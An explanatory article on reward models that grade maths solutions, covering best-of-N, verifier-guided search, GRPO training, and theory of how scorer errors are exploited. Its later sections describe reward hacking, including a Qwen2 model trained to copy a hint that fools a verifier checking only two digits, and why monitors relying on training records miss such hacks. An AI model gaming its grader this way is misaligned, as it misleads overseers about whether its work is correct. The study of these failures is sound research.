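# Reward models for mathematical reasoning: how they fail on unfamiliar solutions and how search and training exploit their errors

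## How solutions to maths problems are scored, searched and used in training

A reward model for mathematical reasoning is a machine-learning model that grades solutions to maths problems, usually solutions that a language model has written. Language models produce text by sampling, so repeated attempts at the same problem can produce different solutions, some right and some wrong. Developers use the grades to choose which answer to return, to decide which unfinished solutions to continue, and to train the language model to produce solutions that get high grades.

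Here *scorer* means any model or program that grades a solution, and *policy* means the language model that writes the solutions. Many researchers call a learned scorer a "verifier", and call the policy a "generator" when they are not training it.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) set out the basic method. The team collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that each take two to eight steps. They used a language model to write 100 solutions to every training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. For each new problem, the second model ranked 100 fresh solutions and the system returned the top one. With 6-billion-parameter models, this did slightly better than a single answer from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. *Solving math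 word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) gave the first thorough comparison between grading whole solutions and grading each step. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied step grading to MATH, a much harder set of competition problems, and released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human judgements on single steps. Most controlled experiments since then have used open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

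### One problem and three solutions

One of the sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues printed is short enough to follow by hand. Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. How much does Jeff get? The answer is 80. Consider three attempts:

- The sound solution: (1) Brad gets x and Jeff gets 4x. (2) Together that is 5x = 100. (3) So x = 20. (4) Jeff gets 4 × 20 = 80.
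- The wrong solution: (1) Brad gets x and Jeff gets 4x. (2) Together that is 5x = 100. (3) So x = 25. (4) Jeff gets 4 × 25 = 100.
- The lucky solution: (1) Brad gets x and Jeff gets 4x. (2) Together that is 4x = 100. (3) So x = 25. (4) Jeff gets 4 × 25 = 80.

The sound and wrong solutions closely follow ones written by OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter models. The lucky solution, made up for this example, leaves out Brad's share and then makes a multiplication error that cancels out the first mistake.

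An *answer checker* is a program or model that compares a solution's final answer with a reference answer. It accepts the sound and lucky solutions and rejects the wrong one. It needs the reference answer, so it can't be used on a problem that nobody has solved yet. Simple rule-based checkers can also treat equivalent answers, such as "2 hours" and "120 minutes", as different (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025, *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*).

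An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a learned scorer that gives one grade to a complete solution. Its training labels usually come from checking the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is labelled correct. Trained ORMs do not always reproduce these labels. Cobbe and colleagues show a solution with a correct answer but a faulty explanation that their scorer graded low. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that their ORM's predictions agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with its own training labels, though they warned that this might be peculiar to GSM8K.

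A *process reward model* (PRM) is a learned scorer that grades each step. In the strict version, the target for a step is 1 if that step and all earlier steps are correct, and 0 otherwise. The wrong solution therefore gets 1, 1, 0, 0. The lucky solution gets 1, 0, 0, 0, even though its final answer is correct.

An *outcome value model* (OVM) looks forward instead. It estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, showed that such a model needs no step labels at all. Give every step of a sampled solution the same label y, which is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and train the model to minimise the squared error. Suppose n sampled solutions pass through the same partial solution, and the model gives that partial solution the score v. The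 error to minimise is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v-y_i)^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i .$$

The ideal score for a step is the share of sampled solutions passing through it that end correctly. If ten samples pass through "5x = 100" and nine of them reach the correct answer, 80, the ideal score is 0.9.

The table shows the grades a perfectly trained scorer of each type would give. The OVM figures are invented, but their pattern follows from how an OVM scores solutions. The sound and wrong solutions share their first two steps, so their first two scores must be the same. The lucky solution's score jumps at the end, once its answer is visible.

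| Scorer | Sound solution | Wrong solution | Lucky solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | accept | reject | accept |
| ORM | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PRM, steps 1 to 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| OVM, steps 1 to 4 | 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 1 |

Correctness and value also differ in a way the table does not show. A step's correctness does not depend on who wrote it, but its value in the OVM sense depends on the policy that has to complete the solution. A correct step can have a low value if a weak policy usually makes mistakes in the steps that follow.

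Scorers also differ in how they produce a score. A *discriminative verifier* outputs one directly. A *generative verifier* is a language model that first writes an assessment, from which the score is derived. The score can be, for instance, the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as its last word. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that generative verifiers typically do better than discriminative ones built on the same base model, but take more computation to run.

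### Where step labels come from

Labels for final answers cost almost nothing. Step labels are harder to get, and there are three main sources.

To get step labels from people, Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first major mistake. This was the first step that stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right solution. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. After dropping unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, about a fifth of the data, the researchers had 1,560 labelled solutions with 9,856 step labels.

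*Monte Carlo rollouts* replace human annotation with repeated sampling. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it eight times, and checked the eight final answers. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. Suppose the wrong solution above is cut off after "x = 25". If seven continuations reach 100 and one corrects the error and reaches 80, the soft label is 0.125 but the hard label is 1, so a false step enters the training data as a good one. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels because these fitted a standard language-model pipeline, and collected labelled steps for around 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions without human marking. *R-PRM* (2025) describes the bias and noise in such labels as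 inevitable.

The remaining source of step labels is another language model, which reads the solution and judges each step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats this as the main automated alternative to inferring step quality from final outcomes. A judge can reject the step "x = 25" without sampling any continuations, but its own mathematical ability limits how accurate its labels are.

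Models called PRMs can be trained on different kinds of labels. Math-Shepherd calls its model a process reward model, but its labels measure the chance of eventual success, which is what an OVM estimates. Two PRMs may therefore disagree about a step because they were trained to predict different things.

### Turning step scores into one score

A PRM scores each step of a solution, but ranking complete solutions requires a single score for each. Suppose an imperfect PRM gives the steps of the sound solution 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, and those of the wrong solution 0.95, 0.95, 0.1 and 0.6.

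Taking the *last step's* score gives 0.9 against 0.6. *Rewarding Graph Reasoning Process makes LLMs more Generalized Reasoners* (2025) uses this as one of its two options, and it suits a scorer whose final score already reflects all the earlier steps. Taking the *minimum*, as Wang and colleagues do, gives 0.9 against 0.1. This treats a solution as only as good as its weakest step, so a single step wrongly scored low can give a good solution a low overall score.

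The *sum* is 3.7 for the sound solution and 2.6 for the wrong one. Sums are natural in reinforcement learning, where the usual objective is the total reward collected along the way, but they grow with length. Adding ten harmless restatements worth 0.9 each to the wrong solution raises its total to 11.6, while its minimum stays at 0.1. A policy in training can exploit this by padding its solutions.

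### Choosing among finished solutions

In *best-of-N*, the policy writes N complete solutions and the system returns the one with the highest score. A common variant adds the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total, so a single overrated solution can lose to several that agree on a different answer.

Wang and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a 500-problem subset of MATH. They got 39.4% of the problems right by plain majority vote, 40.4% by selecting with an ORM and 44.5% by selecting with their PRM. Selection cannot return a correct solution that the policy never wrote, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of problems with at least one correct sample, which researchers call *coverage*. The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers is the share of problems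 where the policy wrote a correct solution but the scorer chose a wrong one.

### Searching step by step

*Verifier-guided search* applies the scorer to unfinished solutions. The standard form is step-level beam search. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes it with two settings, the number of candidates (K) and the number kept (b). With K = 8 and b = 2, the policy writes eight versions of the first step. The scorer ranks them, the system keeps the best two, and the policy writes four continuations of each, which makes eight candidates again. The cycle repeats until both remaining solutions are complete.

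On the problem of Jeff and Brad, a good scorer would reject "4x = 100" at the second step, so the search would spend no more computation on it. A bad one might keep it and reject "5x = 100", and plain beam search cannot return to a discarded path. Lookahead search, which *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also examines, tries to reduce that risk by running each candidate a few steps further and scoring the point it reaches. This uses more computation and still relies on the same scorer.

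Early results were mixed. Uesato and colleagues found that ranking after every step was 1 to 2 percentage points worse than ranking finished solutions, but the method is still in use. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PRM-based search reaches accuracy comparable to the 32-billion version on three maths datasets.

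### Training on the score

Unlike search, reinforcement learning changes the policy, making it more likely to produce highly rewarded solutions. The most common method in this literature is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train an additional model to predict the expected reward. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of a group of attempts at the same question.

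For each question the policy writes G solutions, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The *advantage* of solution i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ is the average of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token in the solution, and a negative one pushes it down, within a limit on how far one update can go. Take a group of four, made up of the three solutions above and a fourth that gives Jeff 400 dollars. An answer checker pays 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +1, −1, +1 and −1. The training reinforces the lucky solution exactly as strongly as the sound one.

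If a PRM now supplies the rewards, with 0.9 for the sound solution and 0.1 for each of the others, the sound solution gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the rest about −0.58. This is an improvement, but problems arise when all four solutions in a group are wrong and the PRM gives them 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.14. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small gap, and the slightly overrated solution again gets 1.73. An answer checker would have given all four a reward of zero, so the group would have provided no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on answer correctness alone, filters out such groups and keeps only those with at least one correct and one incorrect solution. A learned scorer almost never produces an exact tie, so its noise can become a training signal.

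### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

A scorer makes a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong solution and a *false negative* when it rejects a correct one. If it accepts a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, that is a false positive when solutions are judged by their reasoning, but not when they are judged only by their answers. In the best earlier system that Uesato and colleagues compared with their own, 14% of the solutions with right answers contained at least one bad step.

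A scorer is more likely to make errors under *distribution shift*, when the data it grades differs from the data it learned from. *Question shift* is a change in the problems, such as to harder ones or to another branch of maths. Yu and colleagues, for example, trained on MATH problems of difficulty levels 1 to 4 and tested on level 5. *Step shift* is a change in how solutions are written, because a different policy writes them or training has altered the original policy.

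*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) reports a plausible case of step shift. The scorer, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, was trained on solutions from a weaker 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and its gains were smaller on another policy's solutions. The paper suggests that the scorer probably gives low marks to steps from which the weak model could not reach the answer, even where a stronger policy could. This is expected with Monte Carlo labels, because they are based on whether the weak model reached the answer.

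Optimisation also causes a distribution shift, even when the questions and the policy stay the same. Suppose that on some hard problem one sample in a thousand is a wrong solution that the scorer rates above every correct one. Such a solution appears about 1% of the time among ten samples but 63% of the time among a thousand, and best-of-N returns it whenever it appears. The scorer is no worse than before, but selecting from more samples exposes its mistakes more often. Beam search selects by score at every step. Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the policy so that overrated solutions become common, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit the scorer's systematic quirks in this way.

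*Reward hacking* occurs when errors in the scorer raise a solution's grade without a matching rise in correctness. The term does not imply an intention to cheat. *Overoptimisation* means continuing selection or training after true quality stops improving. Cobbe and colleagues observed overoptimisation in 2021, when their 6-billion-parameter system improved as they raised the number of solutions per problem to 400, then began to get worse as they added more.

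## What theory predicts when the scorer makes mistakes

The simplest scorer to analyse is a verifier that only accepts or rejects solutions. Suppose the policy keeps writing solutions to one problem until the verifier accepts one, and the system returns that solution. The probability that this solution is correct depends on three numbers: p, the share of the policy's solutions that are correct; the true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts; and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong solutions that it accepts.

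### A ceiling that more samples cannot raise

On any one attempt, the chance of a correct and accepted solution is p × TPR, and the chance of a wrong and accepted one is (1 − p) × FPR. The system discards everything else, so the probability that the returned solution is correct is

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{p\cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{p\cdot \mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}} .$$

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More sampling makes the verifier more likely to accept a solution, but it does not change the proportion of accepted solutions that are correct.

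For a problem with p = 0.3, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1, the accuracy is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. For a harder problem with p = 0.05, the same TPR and FPR = 0.3, it is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.285), or about 14%. The lower p alone would reduce the accuracy to 32%, and the higher FPR alone would reduce it to 56%.

The acceptance rate does not show this, because the verifier accepts 34% of the solutions to the easier problem and 33% of those to the harder one. In both cases, the system stops after about three attempts on average. Best-of-N with the same verifier has the same limit. With 100 samples for the harder problem, at least one is correct over 99% of the time, but the system picks a correct one only about 14% of the time.

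Rejecting more of the wrong solutions does raise the ceiling. *T1* (2025) includes a proof for best-of-N in a toy setting, where the policy is right half the time and the verifier makes random mistakes: a verifier that rejects more wrong answers gives higher accuracy for every N of at least 2. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse the accept-the-first procedure exactly. When nothing limits how far the returned answers may depart from the policy's usual output, their shortfall from perfect accuracy is

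$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})}{a}\right),$$

where a is the share of all solutions that the verifier accepts. For the easier problem this gives 0.21, which matches the 79% above.

### When another attempt costs more than it gains

A wrong answer can be worse than no answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −c, and returning nothing is worth 0. At 79% accuracy, returning an accepted answer is better on average than returning nothing as long as c is below about 3.9. At 14% accuracy, c must be below about 0.16.

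Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024) tested this kind of trade-off on programming tasks. They used the ordinary unit tests of two coding benchmarks as verifiers, then checked the accepted programs against much larger hidden test suites. Weaker models produced more false positives, which decreased roughly linearly as single-attempt accuracy rose. In many cases a weaker model could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

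They then drew up to 200 programs per task and varied the penalty for a wrong program from 0 to 8 times the benefit of a correct one. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero when the penalty for a wrong program was high. Tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and an accepted program for a hard task is more likely to be wrong. This evidence comes from code. The ceiling formula applies equally to maths, but the false positive rates may differ.

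### Stricter thresholds and the corner of the ROC curve

When a scorer gives graded scores, the developer can raise the ceiling by choosing the acceptance threshold. A higher threshold lowers both the TPR and the FPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a given problem, accuracy depends only on p and this curve. As the threshold rises and the FPR approaches zero, the accuracy approaches

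$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+1-p},$$

where s is the slope of the ROC curve at zero false positives. Roughly, s measures how much more likely a correct solution is than a wrong one to get a top score. With p = 0.3, a slope of 9 gives the familiar 79%, and a slope of 100 gives 98%. If some correct solutions score above every wrong one, accuracy reaches 100% at a finite average number of samples. Best-of-N approaches the same limit as accepting the first solution above a strict threshold, though under weak assumptions it is less accurate for the same amount of computation.

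The slope in that corner is hard to infer from small experiments. With a small budget, the threshold has to be low, so the early gains come from discarding the lowest-scoring solutions, while accuracy at a large budget depends only on the highest-scoring ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that two scorers can have identical accuracy up to a given budget, yet one can end at 0% and the other at 100% as the budget grows. If the ROC curve has the usual concave shape, accuracy cannot fall, but it may still stay where it is or climb to 100%. On one GSM8K question, with solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy with different verifiers rose at a similar rate at first and then diverged.

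This also limits what an ordinary test of a scorer can show. Average accuracy on a test set barely reflects the rare overrated solutions that heavy sampling exposes. If the scorer overrates one in a thousand wrong solutions to a problem, measuring that rate takes thousands of wrong solutions to that problem.

### Best-of-N as a contest between two top scores

Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scored correct solution outscores the highest-scored wrong one. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) work out how this comparison changes as N grows.

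Suppose that on one problem the scores of correct solutions follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean μc and standard deviation σc. The scores of wrong solutions follow another, with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ is close to

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

The mean stays fixed and the other term keeps growing, so with enough samples the group with the larger spread wins. The means decide what happens at first and the spreads decide what happens in the end:

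| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | Correct solutions | Rises |
| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong solutions | Correct solutions | Falls, then rises |
| Wrong solutions | Wrong solutions | Falls |

If the spreads are equal, selection favors the group with the higher mean score. Yano and colleagues identify reward hacking with the rise and fall in the second row. In that case, correct solutions score higher on average, but accuracy still falls under heavy selection because the scores of wrong solutions vary more and a few are extremely high.

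Setting the two approximate maxima equal and solving for n gives the point at which the wrong solutions catch up:

$$n^{*}=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If scores for correct solutions have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, and scores for wrong solutions have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1.5, n* is e², or about 7. Reducing the spread for wrong solutions to 1.25 raises n* to e⁸, or about 3,000. Small errors in measuring the spreads therefore cause huge errors in n*.

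The formula keeps only the leading term of each maximum and ignores p, so n* is a rough crossover point, not the best N. The two can be far apart. In the example with spreads of 1 and 1.25, if 30% of samples are correct, accuracy peaks at about 55% with around 40 samples and drops to about 43% by 3,000. The size of the gap depends on the settings, since n* agreed well with the observed peak in the simulations that Yano and colleagues ran with artificial Gaussian scores.

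They also tested the idea on real scores. Six general-purpose reward models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, scored 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a policy, from maths and coding benchmarks. In the settings they tabulated, correct solutions always had the higher average score, and wrong solutions had the larger variance except with one 4-billion-parameter scorer on MATH. In 71% of individual cases, both were true, which is the pattern that should eventually cause a decline.

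Overall accuracy still kept rising. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, it went from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192, but on the cases the team classed as reward hacking, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. The eventual decline can begin far beyond any budget a developer would use, and where it does occur, average accuracy can hide it. The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful, which matters because the shape of the tail determines n*. For the RAMO scorer's grades of one policy's correct MATH solutions, a Gaussian passed a goodness-of-fit test in 47% of cases, compared with 81% for a skewed distribution with heavier tails.

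### Stopping before the wrong solutions catch up

Yano and colleagues turn the formula into a rule for stopping early. After at least 32 samples, the system fits two overlapping Gaussians to the scores so far, without knowing which solutions are correct. It treats the group with the higher mean as the correct solutions. If the other group has the larger spread and the number of samples has passed the estimated n*, it stops sampling.

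The rule's main benefit was that it needed fewer samples. With the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork scorer and a budget of 8,192 samples, it used 28% fewer and left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.4%. On the reward-hacking cases, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still well below the 15.7% that plain best-of-N reached with 32 samples.

The rule depends on the scorer giving correct solutions higher scores on average. In 11% of cases it did not, so the fitted groups would be mislabeled. The rule does harm only if the scores of correct solutions also have the larger spread, because it then stops before a late recovery. That happened in 1.4% of cases, and requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two means cuts this to 0.4%. All these figures come from well-known benchmarks, though, and a scorer is most likely to rate wrong solutions higher on material unlike its training data.

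### Fitted curves from before the theory

Researchers measured the rise and fall of true quality before they could derive it from theory. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied GPT-3 models that follow written instructions, a task where quality depends on human preference. Because human ratings were too expensive, the team used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on data labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

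They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the proxy. In both formulas, α determines the initial gain and β the later loss. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The KL divergence with n samples is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Best-of-n therefore needs a very large number of samples to go far past its peak.

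The team found these formulas empirically, by trying several and keeping the ones that fit the data. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning (RL) probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The same d also means different things for the two methods, because RL reaches a much larger KL divergence for the same gain. Neither formula describes the share of maths problems solved.

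Gao and colleagues also explain that if the proxy score is the sum of the true score and noise, and these two are independent and Gaussian, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the true score on average, though by less than the proxy score suggests. Since the gold score did fall, the errors must have had some other structure. Yano and colleagues describe one possibility, in which the scores of wrong solutions are more spread out than those of correct ones.

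Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, extend this line of work to include the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. They derive an upper bound on performance and construct a procedure that can reach it. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Like the earlier work, theirs concerns preference scores.

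### Random errors in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes p, so the ceiling for selection does not directly apply. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO with a yes-or-no verifier that makes random mistakes. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct solutions that the verifier rejects.

On average a correct solution earns a reward of 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR. In GRPO's advantage formula the group mean cancels out of this comparison, so the expected advantage of a correct solution over a wrong one is

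$$\frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}}{\sigma}=\frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

Here σ is again the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and J, known as Youden's index, equals TPR − FPR. In an idealised version of training with very small steps, the share of correct solutions changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

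- If J is above zero, p rises towards 100%.
- If J is zero, training makes no systematic difference.
- If J is below zero, p falls towards zero.

Rad and colleagues predict that as long as J stays positive, noise slows learning without changing where it ends. In training runs on Python tasks with injected errors, learning changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

On the harder problem from earlier, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.3, so J is 0.6. The analysis predicts that training will raise accuracy to 100%, even though selection with the same verifier cannot raise it above 14%. Repeated rounds of selection show how both can be true. Suppose developers retrain the policy to imitate the accepted solutions, and repeat the process. If the verifier still accepts 90% of correct and 30% of wrong solutions in every round, accuracy rises from 5% to 14%, then to 32%, 59%, 81% and 93%.

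That condition holds if the verifier's errors are random and independent each time it grades a solution. A learned scorer usually gives the same solution the same grade every time. Suppose instead that a fixed 30% of the wrong solutions and a fixed 90% of the correct ones always pass. After the first round the policy produces only solutions that pass, so the second round accepts all of them and accuracy stays at 14%. Dorner and colleagues prove a matching result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal policy approaches the distribution that accept-the-first sampling gives.

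The J analysis therefore covers only random errors, meaning errors whose probability depends only on whether the solution is correct. It also assumes that the policy sometimes solves the problem, since training cannot reinforce a solution that never appears. Even for random errors, J does not fully determine how much damage they do. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that false positives did more damage than false negatives at equal J in experiments by Rad and colleagues.

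Some natural errors behave roughly as the analysis predicts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming tasks with weak unit tests, which accept too many programs but still separate right from wrong on average. J was well above zero. Wrong programs that passed became less common in one of the three model families tested and held steady in the other two, although the analysis predicts that they eventually die out. Close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests still went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

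### Errors that the policy can learn to produce

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the solution such as its format or a particular word. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse such errors directly. Their verifier is fixed and accepts every correct response, but it also accepts some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let a be the share of responses the verifier accepts and h the share of those that are hacks. The share of correct responses is then a(1 − h). In their model, training always pushes a up, but h can go either way. If a rises from 50% to 60% while h rises from 20% to 40%, the average reward increases by 10 percentage points and correctness falls from 40%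 to 36%. In general, correctness falls whenever

$$a\,\frac{dh}{dt}>(1-h)\,\frac{da}{dt}.$$

To find out when h grows, they split responses into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group they take the direction in parameter space that most increases its log-probability, written s with the group's letter. The share of hacks among accepted responses grows exactly when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+h\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0 .$$

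The squared term is never negative and reflects the reward that hacks already receive. With the directions held fixed, it grows as hacks become more common, so hacking can reinforce itself. The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. Suppose a policy learns to lay out its steps neatly because correct solutions tend to be neat. If neatness is even more typical of the wrong solutions that fool the scorer, learning it will raise the share of hacks. When the first term is negative enough, the share of hacks shrinks even though the scorer's error is exploitable.

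Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record, which contains the questions, responses and verifier's verdicts, is not enough to tell whether any accepted responses are hacks. The record would be the same whether every accepted response was correct or some were hacks. A monitor that relies only on this record therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and a correction based only on it cannot guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. Such a guarantee requires outside information about correctness, such as audits of some of the accepted responses.

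They illustrated this with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and a digit-replacement task. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct. A correction based on audits of a quarter of the accepted responses raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%.

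If the model began by reproducing that mixture, the verifier's initial FPR was 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Its FNR was zero, so J was about 0.57, and the analysis for random errors would have predicted steady improvement. The experiment taught the model the hack in advance and made it unusually easy to find, so it shows that a collapse can happen but not how often it does. The mathematics also describes ordinary gradient ascent on the reward, without GRPO's normalisation within groups. Gupta and Joshi list a theory of exploitable errors for group-based methods as an open problem.

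### Which assumptions distribution shift breaks

| Result | Main assumptions | Effect of distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ceiling | One problem, independent samples, known p, TPR and FPR | Harder problems lower p and may raise the FPR, so a ceiling estimated on familiar problems is too high |
| Dorner and colleagues: ROC limit | Known ROC curve for this problem and policy | A new problem or policy has a different curve, including the corner near zero false positives |
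| Yano and colleagues: crossover and stopping rule | Independent samples, roughly Gaussian scores; for the rule, a higher mean for correct solutions | Unfamiliar solutions can change the spreads or reverse the order of the means |
| Gao and colleagues: fitted curves | Same kind of task and reward model as in the fit | New tasks need new coefficients and possibly a new formula |
| Rad and colleagues: sign of J | Errors depend only on correctness; some samples are correct | Error rates drift as the policy changes, and J can change sign |
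| Moya and colleagues: growth of hacks | Fixed verifier, no false negatives, exact gradient steps | The scorer may reject correct solutions in an unfamiliar style |

The formulas for the ceiling and the ROC limit still hold after a shift if their inputs describe the new problem and the new policy. Their predictions can be wrong when error rates measured on one collection of solutions are applied to another. Averaging across problems can also mislead, because the formulas apply to one problem at a time. A scorer with J = 0.8 on four fifths of the problems and J = −0.2 on the rest has an average J of 0.6, which looks safe, but training would push the policy towards wrong solutions on the fifth where J is negative.

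The analysis by Moya and colleagues allows for a changing policy, since the verifier's verdict on each response stays fixed and only the frequency of each response changes. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that TPR and FPR may drift during training, in which case J gives only the current direction of learning. The drift can be large. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weak generators but only 17% of those from strong ones. With strong generators, its FPR is therefore 0.83, and J stays above zero only if the verifier rejects fewer than 17% of correct solutions.

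## Benchmark measurements on harder problems, other subjects and new generators

The formulas above assume we know a scorer's error rates. Researchers measure them by collecting a fixed set of solutions, determining which are correct, and comparing the scorer's grades with those labels. These tests don't use the grades to select solutions or train a model, so they show how accurately a scorer grades unfamiliar material before optimisation adds further errors.

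### Finding the first wrong step

In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts looked for the first wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions. Of these, 400 were for problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each were for problems from MATH and two sets with olympiad problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Because models divide their text into steps differently, the team used a Qwen model to divide the solutions again so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning.

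The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in maths and could consult a reference solution. Three of them judged each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. If no three gave the same verdict, the team dropped the solution. The team discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation. These were probably harder to judge than the rest, so the finished set may be somewhat easier than its sources.

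A scorer has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. In the wrong solution to the Jeff and Brad problem, the first wrong step is step 3, where x becomes 25, so flagging step 4 earns no credit. A PRM's response is the first step it classifies as wrong. If the PRM gives graded scores, this is the first step that scores below a chosen threshold.

The final score combines two accuracies. If a is the share of faulty solutions in which the scorer finds the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes as error-free, then

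$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

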